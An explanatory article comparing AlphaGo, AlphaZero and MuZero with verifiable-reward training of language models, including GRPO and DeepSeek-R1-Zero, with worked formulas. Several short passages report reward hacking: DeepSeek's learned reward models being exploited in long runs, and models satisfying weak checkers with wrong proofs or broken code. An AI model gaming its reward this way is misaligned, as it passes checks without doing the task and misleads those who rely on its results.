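# Does training on verifiable rewards revive the game-playing reinforcement learning program?

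## What was the game-playing program, and what would its return require?

From 2016 to about 2020, DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company owned by Google, published a series of systems that played board games better than any human. The most famous was AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero followed, each needing less help from people than the one before. All four learned by reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which a system tries things, receives a score and adjusts itself to score better next time.

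Since late 2024, AI companies have used reinforcement learning to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. Many people call this the return of the AlphaGo recipe, but that recipe had several ingredients, and DeepMind changed them from one system to the next.

### Reinforcement learning on a Go board

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround empty territory and capture the other's stones. The rules are simple, and the game ends with a winner and a loser. But no computer can enumerate all the possible lines of play. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, counts around 150 moves to a game with around 250 choices at each, which makes a tree of roughly 10³⁶⁰ nodes.

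Older game programs combined a search function, which looked ahead through possible moves, with an evaluation function, which scored each resulting position. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, traces this design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, still used it. The design worked poorly for Go, because there were too many sequences of moves to search and good positions were too hard to tell from bad ones. From 2006, Monte Carlo tree search made Go programs much stronger by sampling sequences of moves instead of trying them all, but the programs then stayed at around the level of a strong amateur for years.

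AlphaGo added two learned components to this search, a policy and a value function. A policy assigns a probability to each possible next action. On a Go board, it might assign 40 percent to one point, 20 percent to another, and almost nothing to nearly all the rest. A value function estimates how likely the current position is to end in success, so a value of 0.7 would mean about seven wins in ten. In AlphaGo, both were neural networks that took the board as input, much as an image classifier takes a picture.

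The score in Go is an outcome reward, which comes only at the end of an attempt and doesn't show which moves were good. AlphaGo's training handled this crudely, by making the moves the policy had played a little more likely after a win and a little less likely after a loss. A single game provides almost no useful information, because winners also play bad moves, but the luck averages out over more than a million games.

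Those games came from self-play, in which a system plays against itself or earlier versions of itself. Human experts are few and slow, but a copy of the system is always available and is always an opponent of roughly the right strength.

In real matches, AlphaGo chose its moves using a Monte Carlo tree search rather than simply playing the policy's top choice. The search simulated many possible continuations, returning most often to moves that had done well so far but also trying some neglected ones. AlphaGo then played the move that had fared best. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, explain how the two networks kept the search tree manageable. The policy network narrowed the tree to promising moves, and the value network made it shallower by evaluating positions without playing the game to the end.

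### AlphaGo and move 37

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) reported in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none and had won 99.8 percent of its games against other Go programs. DeepMind first trained the policy to imitate about 30 million moves by strong human players, then improved it through self-play. Dean reports that, without any search, the policy won 11 percent of its games against Pachi, an open-source Go program, before self-play and 85 percent afterward.

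AlphaGo then beat Lee four games to one in Seoul. Experts in computer games had thought such a result was at least ten years away.

People still discuss AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game. It surprised the commentators, almost all of whom thought no human would have played it. Google, in its own account of the match, put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and went on to lose the game. He said afterwards that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities, but that this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

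As Dean explains, the 1 in 10,000 figure comes from AlphaGo's imitation policy, the network that had learned to predict what strong human players do. It therefore estimates how likely such a player was to choose the move and doesn't measure how good the move was. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page gives the same figure for a human move two games later, Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which helped him to his only win.

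The imitation policy, which suggested moves to AlphaGo's search, gave move 37 a probability of almost zero. What the search found by looking ahead must have outweighed that low probability. The search's estimates of who was winning came largely from a value function trained on self-play, so lookahead and self-play led AlphaGo to a move that its imitation of human players had counted against.

*From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), written by DeepMind's co-founder ten years later, presents AlphaGo's move as the signal that AI techniques were ready for real scientific problems. Dean basically agrees with a DeepMind engineer who called AlphaGo a very simple program, in that it combined existing methods at very large scale with a lot of careful engineering. The two views are compatible, because a simple method can find surprising moves if it has enough games to learn from and an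 accurate score at the end of each.

### What each successor removed

AlphaGo Zero, introduced in October 2017, learned without human games. Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, gave the system only the rules, and it began by playing at random. After three days of self-play, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee. After 40 days, it was also stronger than AlphaGo Master, a later version that had beaten Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player.

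AlphaGo Zero used search in training as well as in play, a difference from the original AlphaGo that matters at least as much here. In the original, search helped to choose moves during a match but was not used to train the policy. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe a loop in which the network guides a search, which picks better moves than the network would alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict those moves and who won. The improved network guides the search in the next round of games, which are of higher quality. Silver and Hassabis write that the method was more powerful because it was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

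Two months later, AlphaZero removed the built-in knowledge specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero had exploited the fact that a Go position stays essentially the same when rotated or reflected, which isn't true of chess, and had assumed that every game ends in a win or a loss. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) dropped both assumptions and ran one algorithm, with almost identical settings, on chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Within 24 hours it played all three at a superhuman level. In 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, while examining about 80 thousand positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

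Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, objected that the match had used a year-old version of the program with odd settings. The objection was fair, but AlphaZero also won a 1,000-game match under conditions closer to those of a computer chess tournament, with 155 wins and 6 losses, in results DeepMind published in 2018. A more lasting qualification is that DeepMind trained a separate instance of AlphaZero for each game, so the network that played chess could not play Go, even though the algorithm was general.

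In November 2019, MuZero removed the need to give the search the rules. AlphaZero could look ahead only because programmers had supplied a perfect simulator, which worked out the board that would follow from any move. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, point out that this requirement had kept such planning out of robotics, industrial control and "intelligent assistants", where no perfect simulator exists. MuZero learned a model to use instead. Given an internal summary of the situation and a possible action, the model predicts the immediate reward, the policy and the value, which are the three things the search needs. It does not have to reproduce the board or the screen.

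This was enough to match AlphaZero in chess and shogi and do slightly better in Go. The same algorithm also set a record on 57 Atari video games, a standard test on which planning methods had always done badly. It beat the previous best system on 42 of the games.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested what search contributed to MuZero. In Go, longer searches kept making MuZero stronger. In the Atari games they helped only a little, and the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations per move. MuZero played these games well even when it took its moves straight from the policy, which suggests that by the end of training the policy had learned most of what search could offer. But on the game Ms. Pac-Man, a comparable system trained without search improved more slowly and levelled off at a much lower score. This was only one game, and the comparison also changed the training objective. Still,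 the result is a reason to distinguish between using search to train a policy and using it to choose a move.

In all of this work, DeepMind's programs learned from a score that the game supplied. MuZero had to learn how a game unfolds, but the game still supplied the exact points it had earned or whether it had won.

### From games to language

The game-playing program aimed to develop a general method that learns from its own experience, and Go was a means to that end. Google wrote after the Lee Sedol match that DeepMind's founders had set out in 2010 to build general-purpose AI that learns on its own, and that they used games to develop and test their algorithms. A year later, Silver and Hassabis wrote that the ambition was to achieve superhuman performance in the hardest domains with no human input, because human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. They hoped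 to apply similar techniques to protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials.

By that standard the results outside games were real but modest. Dean lists improvements of about 4 percent from applying MuZero's approach to YouTube video compression and on-chip memory use. Versions that DeepMind adapted to a single problem brought improvements of 5 to 30 percent in areas such as chip layout, matrix multiplication and sorting. Dean does not consider AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, a conceptual descendant of AlphaGo, despite its name. Where these methods succeeded, a computer could score each attempt, much as it can in a game, but most of what people want from an AI system has no such score.

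Meanwhile, the main focus of AI research moved to language models. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across an enormous body of mostly human writing. The pretrained model, before any reinforcement learning, is called a base model. It is close to the opposite of AlphaGo Zero because it has learned a great deal from human knowledge but has not been trained on wins and losses.

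Reinforcement learning came back as a later stage of training. Lambert's textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* describes the form that became popular first. The policy is now the language model. It writes responses to prompts, a second network called a reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model towards higher scores. The reward model has learned from human judgements which responses people tend to prefer, so its score is an estimate of approval. This arrangement has no equivalent to the end of a Go game, when the rules determine who has won.

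Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces that estimate with a checker, a program that decides whether an answer earns the reward. The checker may compare a number with a stored solution, run code against a set of tests, or verify a formal proof line by line. Suppose the problem is to find the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5. The model makes several attempts. In each, it writes a chain of thought, the text in which it works towards its answer, and then gives a number. The checker gives a reward of 1 for the correct remainder, which is 1, and 0 for anything else. Training then makes the text of the successful attempts more likely and that of the failures less likely. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on the final answer, just as in Go it depends only on who wins.

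In board game terms, the position is the question plus everything the model has written so far, a move is the next token, and the game ends when the model gives its answer.

### Five parts that can return separately

That similarity is hard to deny, but it covers only one of the game-playing program's five parts. These were an exact outcome reward, problems generated by an opponent, search that improves the policy, learning without human data, and the aim of generality. Hardly any of DeepMind's own systems had all five in full, which shows that the parts are separable.

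| Part | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | MuZero on Atari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact outcome reward | Win or loss | Win or loss, plus draws in AlphaZero | Exact points, many of them during play |
| Problems from an opponent | Yes, earlier versions of itself | Yes, itself | No, the video game sets them |
| Search that improves the policy | Only when choosing moves | In training and when choosing moves | In training and when choosing moves |
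| Learning without human data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Generality | Go only | Go only, then three board games | 57 video games, and the board games too |

So "revival" can be true of some parts of the program and false of others, and people who use the word may have different systems in mind. A language model's reliance on human text is a reason to doubt a revival of AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, but not of AlphaGo, which began with 30 million human moves.

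1. The reward would have to be about as reliable as the rules of Go. There is no way to win a game of Go without winning it, whereas a model might satisfy a weak checker with a wrong proof or a broken piece of code.
2. Something would have to do the opponent's work. Self-play never ran out of fresh positions, and they became harder as the player improved. A fixed collection of mathematics problems does neither.
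3. Search would have to make the policy better, as it did in AlphaGo Zero's training loop. Sampling several answers and rewarding the correct ones is a much weaker relative of this. Whether a long chain of thought amounts to a kind of search is a harder matter, and a good deal turns on it.
4. Learning without human data, taken literally, would rule out a base model altogether. Any system that starts from one fails this part at the outset, however little human help it gets afterwards. That leaves open whether the same training could succeed from a blank start.
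5. Generality is the part on which language models might go beyond the original. AlphaZero was one method that produced a separate specialist for each game, while a language model is a single network that already handles many subjects. The test is whether what it learns from problems with checkable answers also makes it better at work that no program can check.

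## Who says reasoning models repeat AlphaGo, and what do they claim?

People were looking forward to an "AlphaGo moment" for language models before there was much to compare with AlphaGo. In a 2024 Sequoia Capital interview, *Reflection AI’s Misha Laskin on the AlphaGo Moment for LLMs*, Laskin, a former DeepMind researcher, argued that large language models (LLMs) had breadth but lacked the depth to finish tasks reliably. The best coding agents at the time fixed fewer than one in five of the software problems in SWE-bench, a standard test.

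OpenAI released o1 in late 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Both are reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Researchers who compare such models with AlphaGo make at least four different claims:

- The training signal is the same, because a program can mark an answer right or wrong much as the rules of Go decide who has won.
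- The models find solutions that no human showed them.
- Progress no longer depends on human data.
- More computing power will carry the models past human level, as it did in Go.

The claims about the signal and human data describe parts of the game-playing program's method, while those about new solutions and computing power describe its results, which a quite different method might also produce. Few people who draw the comparison make all four claims.

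### An exact reward

In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, published on December 19, 2025, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy explained why verifiable rewards mattered (Karpathy, 2025). At the start of that year, he wrote, labs trained their models in three stages: pretraining, imitation of good example answers, and reinforcement learning from human preferences. Training on verifiable rewards then became a fourth. The second and third stages had been short, but the fourth could run for much longer because its rewards were "objective (non-gameable)". Labs gave it computing power that they had meant for pretraining. Models stayed about the same size while their reinforcement learning runs grew, and Karpathy credits these longer runs with most of the year's progress.

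A language model that trains for long enough against a reward model's estimates tends to exploit the errors in them. The result of a Go game has no such errors, which is why DeepMind could train on millions of games. Karpathy describes the same advantage in the review, though he does not mention AlphaGo.

"Non-gameable" is probably too strong, since a weak checker accepts some bad answers. Karpathy himself has also lost trust in benchmarks, because nearly all of them have checkable answers and a lab can therefore train its model on problems very close to those in the test. He asks what it would look like to beat every benchmark and still not have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities.

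Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had made a similar claim in May, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) that reinforcement learning in language models had "finally worked" and could produce the reliability and performance of a human expert, given the right feedback loop. His claim covers only tasks that supply such feedback, and AlphaGo Zero reached a level well above human experts.

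Even with an identical reward, reasoning models and AlphaGo would not be trained identically. *Eric Jang*, Patel's May 2026 interview about rebuilding AlphaGo with modern tools, contrasts AlphaGo's search, which suggests a better action at every move, with simple reinforcement learning on language models, which has to work out which of more than 100,000 tokens led to the right answer. That contrast holds for AlphaGo Zero, but the original AlphaGo had much the same difficulty as language models. After its policy had learned to imitate human moves, the second stage of training relied on wins and losses alone.

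### Solutions that no human showed them

People began talking about AlphaGo's move 37 again after the release of DeepSeek-R1. Days later, in late January 2025, Karpathy used "move 37" to mean any action that an AI discovers by trial and error and that surprises even experts but turns out to be brilliant. He wrote that such moves can come only from large-scale reinforcement learning, not from imitating experts.

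His December review makes a more modest claim, that reasoning models learn to break a problem into intermediate steps and to go back when an approach fails. Nobody could have written ideal examples of this, because nobody knows what the best chain of thought for a language model looks like. The model has to find what works for it.

But people may use a strategy every day even if it was missing from a model's training examples. Students, for example, break problems into steps and check their work. Move 37 was different because strong players would almost never have considered it.

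In a December 2025 talk at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, Yang Yue of Tsinghua University compared DeepSeek-R1 with move 37 and asked whether language models had reached their AlphaGo moment. Yue, Chen and colleagues argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the answer depends on whether training finds lines of reasoning that the base model could not already produce. They conclude that current open-source methods "may not yet" do this. They also say that Go systems trained from scratch, while language models start from pretraining. This is true of AlphaGo Zero, but the version of AlphaGo that played move 37 was first trained on human games.

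In Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing*, the AI researcher Roberta Raileanu uses AlphaGo's move 37 to argue that, as long as a reward can measure progress, an agent is free to find any solution that earns it, including one no human would try. This freedom doesn't guarantee that the agent will find such a solution.

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who helped to develop o1 and had earlier built superhuman poker programs, has tried to explain how the finding might happen. The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore* records a conversation from around May 2026 in which Francois Chaubard challenged him with a hypothetical model that had seen only examples of bubble sort, a slow way to sort a list. Chaubard thought that no amount of thinking would lead the model to merge sort, which is much faster.

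Brown agreed about that model, and said this was why pretraining data should be diverse. If a model has any chance of producing merge sort, it will eventually do so given enough attempts, and the faster sorting is then easy to see. Good prior knowledge reduces the number of attempts needed by directing them towards promising ideas.

Something like this happened with move 37. The imitation policy gave it a very low but nonzero probability, and the search found that it was worth playing. For language models, it is still unclear how improbable a good answer can be before waiting for it to be sampled becomes hopeless.

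In his March 2026 essay, Hassabis compares AlphaGo with AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind coding agent that searches for more efficient algorithms. He writes that AlphaEvolve had its own "Move 37 moment" when it found a new way to multiply matrices, an operation neural networks depend on. Dean lists AlphaEvolve among the DeepMind systems that do not seem to have inherited AlphaGo's ideas, despite the name. They can both be right, because Hassabis is describing a surprising result and Dean is describing the method behind it. Hassabis also says that "true original invention" would require more, namely inventing a game as deep and elegant as Go.

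### Less dependence on human data

The case for this claim begins with an expected shortage of training data. Ilya Sutskever, another of OpenAI's founders, has compared pretraining data to fossil fuel, which is useful but finite. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a podcast interview from mid-2025, Brown recalls that many OpenAI researchers were first drawn to reasoning and reinforcement learning because they expected to run out of data before computing power.

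Verifiable-reward training eases the shortage in one respect, because the model writes its own chains of thought and people don't have to. Sequoia Capital's interview *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou* goes further and presents self-play as one of the factors that will bring the next level of progress. Antonoglou was an engineer on AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero and later founded a company with Laskin.

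None of this removes the human text that the model first learned from, and Brown doesn't think it should. He told Chaubard that removing human knowledge was the dominant idea in reinforcement learning from 2017 to about 2021, because of AlphaZero's success. Researchers then tried it in StarCraft, a strategy video game, and it did not work very well. Brown suspects the game offered too many possible actions. He thinks learning from scratch could work in principle with a big enough network and enough training, but he does not consider it the right path for the foreseeable future.

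Brown had made a related point on Latent Space. He thinks trying to build a reasoning model on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have achieved almost nothing, just as a pigeon would not get better at chess by thinking about it for a thousand years. He is therefore comparing language models with the original AlphaGo, not AlphaGo Zero.

### More computing power, as in Go

Brown has also set out the most detailed version of the claim about computing power. As he tells it, AlphaGo's success took three steps:

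1. The system learned from human games, which made it strong but not superhuman. Language models have done the equivalent by pretraining on internet text.
2. It used a great deal of computation to choose each move, through Monte Carlo tree search. Reasoning models now do something similar when they write a long chain of thought.
3. It played against itself and went from about human level to far beyond it. Language models, Brown said in mid-2025, had not yet done this.

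In *RL for LLMs*, a lecture at Stanford University, Brown (2026) expands on the second step. He shows that AlphaGo Zero was superhuman with its full search and much weaker without it, and asks whether language models have any general way to use more computation while they answer. One simple way is to generate many solutions and take the most common answer. This raised the score of Minerva, a Google model, from 33.6 to 50.3 percent on a mathematics test, but the gains stopped before 100 samples.

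Reasoning models have come to think for much longer. According to Brown, o1 thought for seconds, its successor o3 for minutes, and OpenAI's gold-medal-level model for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, for hours. With a suitable harness (the tools and control loop around a model), systems now run for days or weeks, and he sees room to go much further. In 2025 he had also named two limits, cost and time. If a model needs three weeks to think, each experiment on it takes at least three weeks, which Brown called perhaps the best argument for expecting slow progress.

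He thinks the third step is a problem for the analogy. Go is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is always the other's loss. In such games, self-play converges on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average, which is what a Go player wants. In rock, paper, scissors, that strategy is to choose each option at random with equal odds.

It is less useful elsewhere, as Brown had learned from Cicero, a program he helped build for the negotiation game Diplomacy. Its seven players must cooperate as well as compete, and a program does badly unless it adapts to the others. In mathematics it isn't even clear what the opponent would do. If one model were rewarded for setting problems that another could not solve, Brown says, it could simply set the multiplication of two 30-digit numbers, which is hard but teaches no interesting mathematics.

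This weakens the claim that computing power will work as it did in Go. AlphaGo Zero used much of its computation for self-play, which kept producing better training games. A language model may answer a question better if it thinks for longer, but the extra thinking does not by itself give it anything new to learn from.

Hassabis is also less committed to the claim than his references to AlphaGo might suggest. He writes that the latest Gemini models, Google's main language models, use "some of the techniques" from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and that a version of Gemini reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO with an approach "inspired by AlphaGo". He does not name the techniques, so it is unclear which parts of the program he thinks have returned. He expects AlphaGo's methods of search and planning to be critical for AGI, alongside Gemini's models of the world and specialized tools. But in OKKY's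 *딥마인드 Demis Hassabis가 말하는 Agent, Memory, 과학의 미래*, a Korean translation of an interview with Garry Tan of Y Combinator, he says there is a roughly even chance that AGI needs one or two more big ideas. The unsolved problems he lists include continual learning, memory and consistency.

Julian Schrittwieser, who worked on AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero and is now at Anthropic, made a narrower claim in 2024. He wrote that AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves mathematical statements, builds on AlphaZero, language models and Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Hassabis calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture, and Dean also counts it as a descendant. Schrittwieser's claim was only about AlphaProof, but he is also optimistic about reasoning models in general. An October 2025 interview with him, on move 37 and scaling up reinforcement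 learning, opened with the line "We're not seeing any slowdown."

### Self-play without an opponent

Brown uses "self-play" in the sense it had in Go, but other researchers use it for almost any training on a model's own outputs. A 2025 method from researchers at MIT, Cornell, the University of Washington and Microsoft is called Reinforcement Learning via Self-Play (RLSP). According to The Decoder's news article *Study*, the model first learns from examples of reasoning by humans or AI. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for exploring different approaches, and a verifier checks its answers. The method improved Llama models' scores on one set of mathematics problems by 23 percent.

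None of this training involves an opponent. The article compares the method with how AI learned chess and Go because the model creates new reasoning paths for itself, but somebody else supplies the problems. In AlphaGo Zero's games, the opponent supplied new problems too. If generating its own attempts were enough to make a model a self-play system, every model trained on verifiable rewards would be one, and the term would no longer describe what was special about AlphaGo Zero.

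The main statements bear on different parts of the five-part test:

| Speaker | Date | Claim | Part of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schrittwieser | 2024 | AlphaProof builds on AlphaZero, language models and Lean | Exact outcome reward, search |
| Douglas, to Patel | May 2025 | Reinforcement learning reaches expert human level with the right feedback | Exact outcome reward |
| Brown, on Latent Space | Mid-2025 | Language models have followed two of AlphaGo's three steps and lack self-play | Search, problems from an opponent |
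| Karpathy | December 2025 | Objective rewards allow much longer training | Exact outcome reward |
| Hassabis | March 2026 | AlphaGo's search and planning will be critical for AGI | Search, generality |
| Brown, in The Transcript Desk | About May 2026 | Learning from scratch is possible in theory but the wrong path for now | Learning without human data |

Brown also told Latent Space that reasoning models can do well where success is not easy to verify. His example was OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports.

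The dissenters also object to different parts of the claim. Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's authors, thinks language models have yet to learn the lesson of move 37, a view stated in the headline of 机器之心's *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026). David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, wants AI to learn more from its own experience than from human text. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that language models represent roughly a quarter of intelligence. Brown closed his Stanford lecture with a passage from Sutton's best-known essay, which names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation.

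## How does training on checkable answers compare with AlphaZero's training, step by step?

Both kinds of training repeat a short cycle in which a model makes attempts, a program scores them, and an update changes the model's weights. In most verifiable-reward training, the score for the final answer is almost the only thing that directly changes the policy, whereas in AlphaZero the result of a game changed the policy only indirectly.

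### One cycle of AlphaZero

AlphaZero was a single neural network with two outputs. For any position *s*, it gave a probability *p* for each possible move and a value *v*, its estimate of the result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win). Its weights started out random, so both outputs were useless at first.

During training, the program played both sides. Before each move it ran a Monte Carlo tree search of 800 simulations. A simulation started at the current position and followed moves down a tree until it reached a position that the search had not yet evaluated. At each point on the way, it took the move *a* with the highest total of

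Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

AlphaZero inherited this rule from AlphaGo Zero, and *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* defines its parts:

- Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through move *a*.
- P(s, a) is the probability that the policy gave the move before any search.
- N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have already taken the move, and N(s) is the total for all moves from that position.
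- c is a constant that sets how much the search explores.

The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the policy rates highly or the search has seldom tried, and it shrinks as visits to a move build up. Suppose that 100 simulations have passed through a position with three possible moves, and that c is 1:

| Move | P | N | Q | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
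| A | 0.60 | 79 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.05 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.35 | 17 | −0.10 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

The next simulation takes move B, although the policy gave it only a 5 percent chance. If B keeps scoring well, the search will keep choosing it. AlphaGo found move 37 in much the same way.

When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once. The search stores the move probabilities and uses the value to update the average for every move along the path. After the last simulation, AlphaZero chooses its actual move at random, in proportion to the visit counts. It also mixes some noise into the probabilities at the top of the tree so that no move is ruled out from the start.

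Say the final counts for A, B and C are 200, 560 and 40. As shares of 800 they are 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, and these are the search probabilities π. The program stores them with the position and plays on. When the game ends, the rules give a result *z* of −1, 0 or +1, and the program attaches it to every stored position, from the point of view of the player whose turn it was. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce this loss:

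l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + λ‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value function. If the network valued a position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, this term is 0.8² = 0.64. The second term, summed over all moves, is smallest when the policy's probabilities match those of the search. In the example, it would fall from about 2.28 to 0.75 if the network learned to give B 70 percent instead of 5. The last term, scaled by a small constant λ, keeps the weights from growing large, which helps prevent the network from memorising its training games.

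The result *z* does not appear in the second term, so the policy learns to prefer move B whether or not the player who chose it won. Results affect the policy indirectly. They make the value function more accurate, which makes the search stronger, which gives the policy better moves to imitate. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* calls search a "policy improvement operator" because it takes a policy and usually returns a stronger one.

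AlphaZero's self-play took a lot of computation. In the AlphaZero paper, Silver and colleagues report 44 million training games of chess in nine hours and 21 million of Go in 34 hours. They used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to play the games and only 64 newer ones to train the network on them.

### One step of GRPO

The usual method for language models is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolution Reasoner*, still describe it as the predominant way to do verifiable-reward training. One step goes like this:

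1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question. It picks each token at random according to its own probabilities, so the answers differ.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward *r*, usually 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. (In *DeepSeekMath* itself, a learned reward model did the scoring.)
3. The method turns each reward into an advantage, A = (r − mean) / standard deviation, where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group.
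4. An update raises the probability of every token in the answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others.

If two answers in a group of eight are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.43, about −0.58. The eight advantages add to zero. A right answer counts for more here because it is rarer. If six of the eight were right, each right answer would get +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73.

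If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no training signal. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries, about 92 percent of its groups of eight will contain no right answer, which is one reason the choice of problems matters so much. AlphaZero avoided this because every search gave the policy something to imitate, even in a lost game.

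The full update has two brakes. For each token, GRPO maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer, and "clip" holds that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, a token in a right answer stops gaining once it has become 20 percent more likely. The other brake is a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. Some later work drops it, including *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a method for training models that use tools while they solve mathematics problems.

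GRPO does not use a value function. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method GRPO is based on, trains one alongside the policy. *DeepSeekMath* drops it because it is usually about as large as the policy and is hard to make accurate at each token when only the last token earns a reward. GRPO instead compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this leaves two sets of model weights to hold in memory instead of three, but that GRPO often needs many more answers to each question.

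### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known early use of GRPO with a checker is the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base, skipping the usual stage of imitating worked examples. DeepSeek thought, much as DeepMind had in 2017, that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could find. Despite the "zero" in its name, the model did not start from scratch as AlphaGo Zero did.

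The reward had two equally weighted parts. For accuracy, a program compared mathematical answers with known solutions or ran code against test cases. The model earned the format reward by putting its reasoning between two markers, so it could still learn something about format from a group of wrong answers. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large training runs.

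At each of the 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. The maximum answer length was 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and 65,536 after it, when both scores and answer lengths jumped.

On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7 percent, well above the average human entrant. These scores are now of historical interest, but the rise drew attention because it was so large and came from such a simple reward. The model's chains of thought also grew steadily longer during training, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it examples of this.

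R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. For DeepSeek-R1, the version meant for users, DeepSeek restored some of the human guidance. The company first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, ran reinforcement learning, trained it on a selection of the resulting answers together with other material, and then ran reinforcement learning again. The last stage included learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, but DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps because longer use led to reward hacking.

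The report also shows that training is sensitive to the clipping setting, ε. In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set ε to 10, so a token's probability could rise to eleven times its previous value before clipping took effect. Lower values cut off learning for too many tokens, and higher ones risked instability.

### One reward for thousands of tokens

Suppose a model makes an algebra mistake early in a long chain of thought, corrects it several thousand tokens later, and reaches the right answer. In the group of eight above, every token in that response would get the same advantage of +1.73, including the tokens containing the mistake. The credit assignment problem is working out which actions deserve credit for a result. GRPO does little to solve it and, like the first AlphaGo's training, relies on luck averaging out over many attempts.

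AlphaZero's search produced a training target for every move, while GRPO uses a single score for a whole answer, even one of 30,000 tokens. This is probably the largest practical difference between the two training methods, and researchers have tried several ways to reduce it.

One approach is to score each step of a solution separately. *DeepSeekMath* tried this with a second model that scored the steps, but those scores are learned estimates, which bring back the weakness that a checker avoids. VinePPO, described in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), gets its estimates from the checker instead. It stops at a point in a partly written answer, has the model finish it several times, and takes the share of correct endings as the value of that point. If six endings in ten are correct before a certain step and only one in ten after it, the step was probably a mistake. Go programs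 before AlphaGo evaluated positions in a similar way, by playing games out to the end. VinePPO did better than ordinary PPO on two standard sets of mathematics problems, but generating the extra endings takes a lot of computation when answers are long.

*SAEPO* (November 2026) uses patterns in the model's internal activity to identify which tokens are relevant to the question, and divides the credit accordingly. Shi and colleagues instead show a copy of the model the correct answer and let it write reasoning that leads there. They then train the ordinary model, which has not seen the answer, towards the copy's probabilities at every token.

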